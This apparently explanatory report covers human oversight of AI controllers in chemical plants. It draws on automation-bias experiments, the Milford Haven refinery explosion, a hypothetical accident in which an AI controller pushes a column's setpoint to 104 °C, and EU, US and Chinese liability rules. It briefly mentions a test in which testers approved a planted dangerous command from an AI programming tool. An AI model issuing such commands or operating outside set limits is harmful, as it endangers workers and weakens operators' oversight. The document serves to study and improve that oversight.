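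Taking over from the machine requires skill at manual control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the process like a beginner. Such an operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

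Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Vigilance experiments cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect trouble, but it's unclear who would notice a broken alarm. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

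The hardest problem is that a plant installs a controller because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator can't redo the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. An AI controller that saves steam through moves no operator had thought of, as at Yokkaichi, does not meet that condition.

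The argument also implies that reliability makes the problem worse. If operators have to take over from an AI controller once every three years, they get one real chance to practise in that time. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short review that reports no new experiments, and some of its evidence is anecdotal. Later researchers have tested several of its claims.

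### What happens when the software is wrong

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but nine kinds of fault could occur in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. The students trained on one day and worked on another, in five 40-minute blocks. Three groups had diagnostic software during the middle three blocks, and a fourth group worked by hand throughout. The researchers warned the first three groups that the software was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The software correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then misdiagnosed the next one.

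| Group (14 students each) | Mean time to identify ordinary faults | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No software | Longer than with software | 1 |
| Software gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 |
| Software also recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 |
| Software also carried out the actions once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 |

The differences between the three software groups' error counts are small enough to be due to chance. All three groups diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students working by hand.

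The software was probably still worth having. If it is wrong in a share *q* of cases and people accept 43% of its wrong answers (18 of 42), their accuracy is roughly

$$1 - 0.43\,q$$

That falls to the unaided 91% only when *q* reaches about 21%. The calculation assumes that people trust poor software as much as good software and that every mistake is equally serious. In a process plant, one wrong diagnosis during an emergency could matter more than a hundred quick, correct ones.

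Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the contradiction, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people can look at contradictory information without really processing it. A plant that logged only which screens its operators opened would not detect this problem.

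How software fails also matters. In another process-control simulation, described in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants came to depend on an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Both failures hurt performance, but the wrong answer reduced accuracy much more. This supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. An AI controller that stops and sounds an alarm is easier to deal with than one that keeps running with a bad setpoint.

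The evidence on lost skill is weaker. When Manzey and colleagues removed the software for the last block, the students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Students whose software had made the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range, while the other software groups improved considerably. That fits Bainbridge's argument, but two hours with an aid can't reproduce the effects of years without practice.

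### Do the findings apply to professionals?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that these results are part of a general trade-off, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance and less work for the operator, but also with worse performance after the automation failed and a poorer understanding of what was going on. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average rank correlation with the degree of automation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance when people had to take over.

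The trade-off was strongest where automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. An AI controller makes that choice in either mode. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested whether more automation harms operators' performance after a failure in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected harm did not appear.

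Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant failed, not the automation that guided the crews through procedures. They also object that the study had only eight crews in each condition, that it did not measure routine performance, and that it tested awareness by having crews say which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did show signs of the trade-off.

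Wickens and colleagues are defending their own model, but their point about the valve is good. The nuclear study is evidence that automation need not make professional crews worse at handling broken equipment, but a crew that handles a broken valve well might still follow bad instructions from the software. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real workplaces.

Other evidence also favours automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports a complex control simulation in which people felt their workload fall as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performed most consistently at the highest level of automation. A lower workload is a benefit if it leaves operators free to think.

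Experience alone is unlikely to protect people from trusting automation too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both beginners and experts do this, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Testers of an AI programming tool were also too trusting in a 2026 Anthropic test, where fewer than one in seven paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. But approving commands is a different job from running a column, and operators who know the equipment may be harder to fool.

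### Milford Haven, 1994

In the student experiments, faults came one at a time. A real emergency can affect many units at once, as one did at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. No AI was involved. This account comes from *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

A severe electrical storm disturbed several units that Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire that led to the shutdown of the crude distillation unit. During the morning, all the cracking company's other units shut down except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The explosion happened about five hours later.

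A faulty valve had closed the outlet of one vessel, but the control system showed the valve as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid could then escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July.

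HSE lists an excessive number of alarms among the failures and says it made the operators' response less effective. To discover that the valve reading was false, someone probably had to notice that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. That comparison is normally simple, but the operators had to make it during a flood of alarms, using control screens that gave no proper overview of the process.

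Alarms can quickly overwhelm an operator. Suppose ten arrive every minute and the operator needs 15 seconds to read and understand each one. After ten minutes, the operator has dealt with 40 and 60 are waiting. If the operator takes them in random order, there is a 60% chance that the most important alarm is still waiting.

Besides the alarms, HSE blames poor maintenance, a modification nobody properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But the accident is still a warning for any plant that counts on operators to override an AI controller. A storm that upsets several units can also produce readings unlike anything in the controller's training. Operators would then have the least attention to spare when the controller most needed supervision.

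### Alarms, displays and explanations

Plants can help operators by cutting the number of alarms and grouping those with a common cause. Bainbridge accepts that operators need alarms to find the right part of a large plant quickly, but recommends some form of alarm analysis because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. The evidence for this comes mostly from accidents like Milford Haven. Cutting alarms is also risky, because an engineer may remove the one that would have revealed an unusual fault.

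Better displays would help operators get the overview they lack. Bainbridge recommends that operators not have to switch between screens to get the information for a single decision or to find out about trouble elsewhere in the plant. For the column, one screen could show the feed, both products, the steam and the AI controller's recent changes. But Bainbridge also suspects that people may learn less about a process if the screen presents it so well that they never have to think about it.

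Showing operators what the automation is doing has had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but could not reproduce them in their third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures. An AI controller that adjusts one setpoint resembles the component-level automation, while one that manages a start-up is closer to the procedural automation, so an explanation panel may not work equally well for both.

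An AI controller's explanation of its actions can't correct bad sensor data. If a tray's thermometer sticks at 91 °C, the explanation may logically be that the tray is too cold and needs more heat, and a language model could make that very convincing. Operators would learn more from an independent temperature reading, which might contradict the explanation.

### Practice and shared work

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. Half an hour of manual control in a 12-hour shift would give up about 4% of whatever the AI controller saves, assuming the operator does no worse than before it was installed. On a column that an unpractised operator could upset badly, the simulator is the better choice. A simple simulator can teach basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast,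 accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants training to teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults.

People seem to become wary of the particular function that has failed during their training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated process. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the alarm function more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of the participants in that study did so. Operators should therefore practise with bad setpoints and wrong advice as well as with an AI controller that stops working,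 although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* expresses doubt that any training can prevent people from following bad advice.

Another proposal is to shift work between the operator and the computer as the operator's workload changes. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions once one task was waiting if the person was controlling manually, or three if an autopilot was on. A study by Ephrath and Young from the same period suggests why this could work. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex simulated cockpit.

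However, people may not cooperate with such a scheme. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer do most of the assigning when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. An adaptive system would be giving work to the machine just as operators were trying to take it back. Everyone also has to know who is doing what at any moment, since nobody will be controlling the column if an operator wrongly thinks the AI controller is running it.

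### When automatic protection is safer

Some faults develop too quickly for people to help. Bainbridge says that failures developing within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers shouldn't build a process if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable. She says shutdown should also be automatic where it is simple and cheap. With slightly slower failures, thoroughly practised manual responses may give people more time. They can work out what to do only when the process will tolerate several minutes of thought.

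The staff at Milford Haven had hours to act, and they still tried to keep the unit running for too long. Unlike a safety shutdown system, people have production targets to meet. Stopping costs money immediately, while carrying on may turn out fine, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence.

But automatic protection covers only the situations its designers prepared for. At Milford Haven, the pressure relief system released liquid from the full vessel into a flare system that couldn't handle it. Someone needed to recognise that danger before the liquid got there, ideally long before the storm, when engineers assessed changes to the plant.

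Bainbridge observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, which is a strong reason to put more human effort into setting goals and reviewing results. An operator may not notice from hour to hour that an AI controller is sending more and more steam to a fouled reboiler, but an engineer comparing a month of valve positions could easily see it. That review comes too late to stop any single bad setpoint, so the plant has to keep its operating limits narrow enough to survive one.

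## Who is accountable for a decision the machine made?

An AI controller can't pay damages or stand trial, so courts look to the people and firms behind its decision. In a plant, that usually means the owner, who has to keep the workplace safe, and often the supplier, whose software may have been defective. The operator on shift is the easiest person to blame but may have had the least influence over what happened.

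### An accident at the column

Suppose a chemical company in the EU buys an AI controller for its distillation column in February 2027. An integrator, a firm that connects equipment from different makers, installs it. For the first tests, the integrator lets the controller move the tray temperature setpoint between 80 and 110 °C. Afterwards, nobody narrows the range to the intended 91.5 to 92.5 °C. In March, the supplier updates the learned model.

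Two weeks later, at 02:00, an unusual feed arrives, and the AI controller raises the setpoint in steps from 92 to 104 °C. An alarm sounds at 02:20. The operator, who is also watching two other columns, switches the controller off at 02:26. By then the pressure has risen, and a worn gasket fails just below the pressure that would have triggered the safety shutdown system. Hot vapour burns a worker, and the sudden loss of pressure wrecks several trays.

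| Party | Case against it | Its best defence | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Took six minutes to act on the alarm | Had three columns to watch and unclear authority to stop the AI | Alarm log, shift roster, written procedures |
| Plant owner | Ran the controller without checking its limits, and left a worn gasket in place | Relied on the integrator's sign-off | Approval of the change, maintenance records |
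| Integrator | Left the test range in place | The contract gave the owner the job of setting the final limits | Configuration history, handover document |
| AI supplier | Its updated model chose 104 °C | Its instructions permitted only the narrow range | Model versions, test results, instructions |

All four cases can be true at once. On these facts, the owner and the integrator look most responsible, because the narrow range would have made the model's bad choice harmless.

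A safety inspector would probably start with the owner. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of the work. Neither the workers' own duties nor hiring outside experts reduces that responsibility. The operator could still face discipline or, under some countries' criminal law, prosecution for negligence. Taking six minutes to respond while watching three columns on a night shift would be a weak basis for either.

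### Does the controller count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems, and an AI controller in a factory isn't automatically one of them. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't mention factories. The column's controller would therefore qualify only if it were a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as large pressure vessels generally do.

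The supplier might object that its software saves steam and has nothing to do with safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly supports that objection because it does not treat AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimization, automation or quality control as a safety component. But the regulation's next paragraph makes an exception for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

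The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, apply the same test to household gas appliances. AI that optimizes combustion is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, but AI that only schedules the heating is not, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. The column's controller looks much more like the first example. But according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

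The owner and supplier could also point to the independent shutdown system. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page accepts a similar argument for electricity grids, where AI that forecasts demand is not high-risk because other equipment handles the core safety functions. The argument is weaker for an AI controller that can push a column to 110 °C, because it acts on the process directly, and in this accident the shutdown limit came too late. It would be strong if software limited the controller to 91.5–92.5 °C and engineers could show that no setting in that range is dangerous. The operating limits may therefore affect the controller's legal category as well as the physical risk.

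A more technical defence is that EU pressure-equipment law generally doesn't cover installations that users assemble on site. A controller that is part of the whole plant's control system may therefore not be a component of any regulated product. The draft guidelines confirm that an add-on or remote service can be high-risk, but they don't resolve this question for process plants.

### What high-risk status would require

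Article 14 of the Act deals mainly with design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier has to provide a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
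- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The last item needs some care on a column, because switching off the AI controller leaves hot liquid boiling. Reaching a safe state then depends on what takes over control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is the plant owner. The owner must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell affected workers and their representatives about the system before using it. If the owner has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the supplier immediately, then the authorities.

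Neither article places a duty on the operator personally. If an owner appointed an operator who couldn't stop the controller, the owner would be in breach.

None of this would bind anyone in the hypothetical accident, which happens in spring 2027, before these rules apply. The amendment moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. When the accident happens, the plant owner's main duty under the Act would be to support its staff's "AI literacy", and it would not have to guarantee any particular level.

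Some controllers may stay exempt for longer. If a supplier puts a type and model of AI system on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining counts as such a change, so a supplier that retrains its system every month would have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

Under Article 25, an integrator that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the supplier's legal role. The supplier then has to share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A supplier could put that restriction in its terms of sale and leave the integrator to certify a model it can't properly inspect.

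### Presses and robots follow another route

In factories that make separate items, much of the AI controls machinery, and the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, so Articles 14 and 26 won't bind the maker or user of an AI-controlled press. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a machine maker won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

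The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. The omission fits a law addressed mainly to makers, but it means that a car-parts factory with an AI-controlled press may have no AI-specific duty to appoint competent overseers with real authority. Any such duty would have to come from general workplace safety law.

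The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Control systems with such behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. It's unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learns in a simulator and then stays fixed until the next update. Excluding such a model would be odd, since a weekly update can change a machine's behaviour as much as continuous learning can.

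Until harmonised standards exist, makers have to assess these risks against current technical standards and the state of science, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

### Who compensates the worker?

In Germany and most US states, an injured worker usually cannot sue the employer because accident insurance pays for workplace injuries instead. The AI supplier has no such protection, so it can become the main target of a lawsuit even when the employer was more at fault.

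The EU's new product liability rules make that claim easier. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so they would cover the controller bought in February. The worker would have to show that the controller was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* notice on the directive.

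Without the supplier's data, a worker could still have no realistic chance of proving that a learned model was defective. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a court order the supplier to hand over relevant evidence once the worker's claim is plausible. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker has shown that a defect is likely.

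*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates, and for security updates it never provides, as long as it controls the software. The supplier therefore can't defend itself against a fault in the March update by showing that the February version was sound. The integrator could also be liable if it substantially modified the controller or sold it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same consequence for firms that put their brand on someone else's AI agent.

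ActuIA also stresses that the rules cover harm to people, not lost money. The directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for business, so the owner can't use it to recover the cost of the trays or the lost production. The owner has to rely on its contracts for those losses, and these often cap what a supplier has to pay.

A directive also has to become national law before a worker can rely on it against a private company. In Austria, Januschewsky found that five days before the deadline, the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

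Each country's own law still governs claims based on negligence. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap this left in assigning responsibility between the firms that build AI and those that use it. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back.

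### Changing a plant in the United States

US process-safety law has less to say about AI and more about the mistake that caused this accident. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule dates from 1992 and covers sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. It requires written procedures for managing any change to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, unless the change is a "replacement in kind". Before making the change, the employer has to address five points:

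- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before starting up the changed process.

Installing an AI controller counts as a change, but a single adjustment from 92 to 92.4 °C within documented limits does not. The 80 to 110 °C test range would have needed its own approval with an end date, and whoever followed up on that date would have found the range still in place.

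The supplier's update is harder to classify. The new model has the same inputs, outputs and purpose as the old one, so the supplier might say that it meets the original design specification, as a replacement in kind must. But the new model selected 104 °C where the old one might not have. A plant has its priorities wrong if it requires a formal review for a new type of valve but installs a new model overnight without one.

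The rule also requires employers to start investigating serious incidents within 48 hours and to keep the report for five years. All these duties fall on the employer. Claims against the AI supplier would mostly come under state product liability law, where courts have not always treated software as a product. The EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents also requires companies to manage changes, so a large European chemical site should have a similar procedure.

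### China's approach

China's Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, makes the head of a business the "first person responsible" for its safety. The law also requires firms that adopt new technology to understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train their workers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but exempt firms that only use the technology internally. An AI controller on a column would therefore mainly raise questions of workplace safety and product quality.

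Naming the top manager prevents a firm from claiming that nobody was in charge, though the head of a company with forty plants has almost no control over one night's setpoints. Chinese industry is also discussing how to test these systems, and a conference in Beijing in early December 2026 held a forum on the reliability testing of industrial AI agents, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

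### Safety standards for AI

Courts and inspectors often use technical standards to judge whether a firm was careful enough. The standards for AI in safety equipment are still limited. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four integrity levels and recommends against using AI to correct faults at the highest three.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements a product could pass or fail. It usefully classifies AI by its relation to the safety function. AI may perform the function itself, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly, or be separated well enough to have no effect. The column's controller is outside the shutdown system but relies on it whenever it pushes the column towards a limit. It therefore counts as affecting the safety function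 indirectly, unless the owner can prove the separation. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements and worked examples.

Under IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The same limit applies to an AI controller in that system, however good its record. If the owner's safety case for the column assumed that the AI would almost never make a dangerous move, the safety case was wrong.

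### Reconstructing the night

To divide responsibility, an investigator would need to know which model version was running, what readings it received and what limits were in force. The investigator would also need the history of who set those limits and a record of what the operator could see between 02:00 and 02:26. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this kind of record "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from source data to decision, action and effect.

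A plant's historian and event log hold much of that chain, but usually not the model. If the supplier overwrites the March version, nobody can rerun it on the same readings to see whether it chooses 104 °C again. The result could have serious legal consequences. If the March version stays near 92 °C, the update is the likely cause. If both versions choose 104 °C, the fault was there when the integrator installed the controller, and better acceptance tests might have found it.

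Retention periods are another weakness. The AI Act's six-month minimum covers only logs under the plant owner's control, and a supplier that runs its model in the cloud may hold the important ones. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to enable records of self-evolving systems' safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, and records of safety software versions for five. Under the product liability directive, an injured worker has three years to sue. A plant that deletes its logs after six months could therefore comply with the AI Act and still have no logs to show a court.

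### What firms have in place

Few manufacturers seem ready for an investigation into a decision made by AI. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), part of a wider survey on AI, found that 7% of manufacturers had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident, although 62% were focusing AI on operations. Only 12% were confident they could pass an independent audit of how they govern AI, compared with 22% across all industries.

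Grant Thornton's summary gives no sample size for these results. If 100 manufacturers answered, the 7% would be seven firms, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 14%. Grant Thornton also sells audit and advisory services, so it stands to gain when confidence in audits is low.

The process industries are probably better prepared for this accident than the figures suggest. A chemical plant without an "AI incident plan" will still have emergency procedures for overpressure and fire. Some firms may also have a plan that they've never tested. An untested plan is easier to excuse at the 48% of the manufacturers that were still piloting AI, as long as the pilot system can't change a setpoint.

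The night shift won't learn from an emergency procedure who may switch off the AI controller, how to preserve the model version or whom to call at the supplier. An afternoon's test would expose these gaps.

### Blame without control

The operator could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the system and the firms behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

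In the best-known recent case, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, and nobody at the company faced a criminal charge for those failings.

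The column's records could also lead people to blame the operator. The event log shows to the second how long the operator took to respond, but not the meeting months earlier at which a manager decided that one person could watch three columns. Because the operator had an override button, it is also easy to argue that they could have prevented everything. But the evidence on human oversight gives reasons to doubt that anyone in that position would have diagnosed the problem in time.

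The usual reply is that firms can prevent this by assigning authority clearly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that this takes more than an organizational chart. Firms also need a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves, according to the article.

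The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a division into four roles. It concerns companies that build general-purpose AI models, but the roles translate well to a plant:

- **Risk ownership:** the production manager answers for the column's operating limits and for accepting each model update.
- **Support and monitoring:** a control engineer checks the AI controller's behaviour and reports problems.
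- **Assurance:** someone outside production tests whether the first two are doing their jobs.
- **Risk oversight:** senior management decides whether the plant should delegate the decision at all, and with how many operators.

The night operator, who isn't on this list, would have the narrower job of stopping the controller when a stated alarm sounds, without asking permission or having to explain the cause first. With that rule in place, it would be fair to ask the operator about the six minutes, and the production manager would have to explain the 80 to 110 °C range.

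This reply is correct but incomplete, because a written assignment can also make the problem worse. If a form names the night operator as "responsible for AI oversight", the firm would want to show it to a court to shift blame onto the operator. The assignment protects the operator only if it comes with enough time, information and authority to do the job. If nobody in the operator's position could have prevented the accident, whoever assigned the role is responsible.
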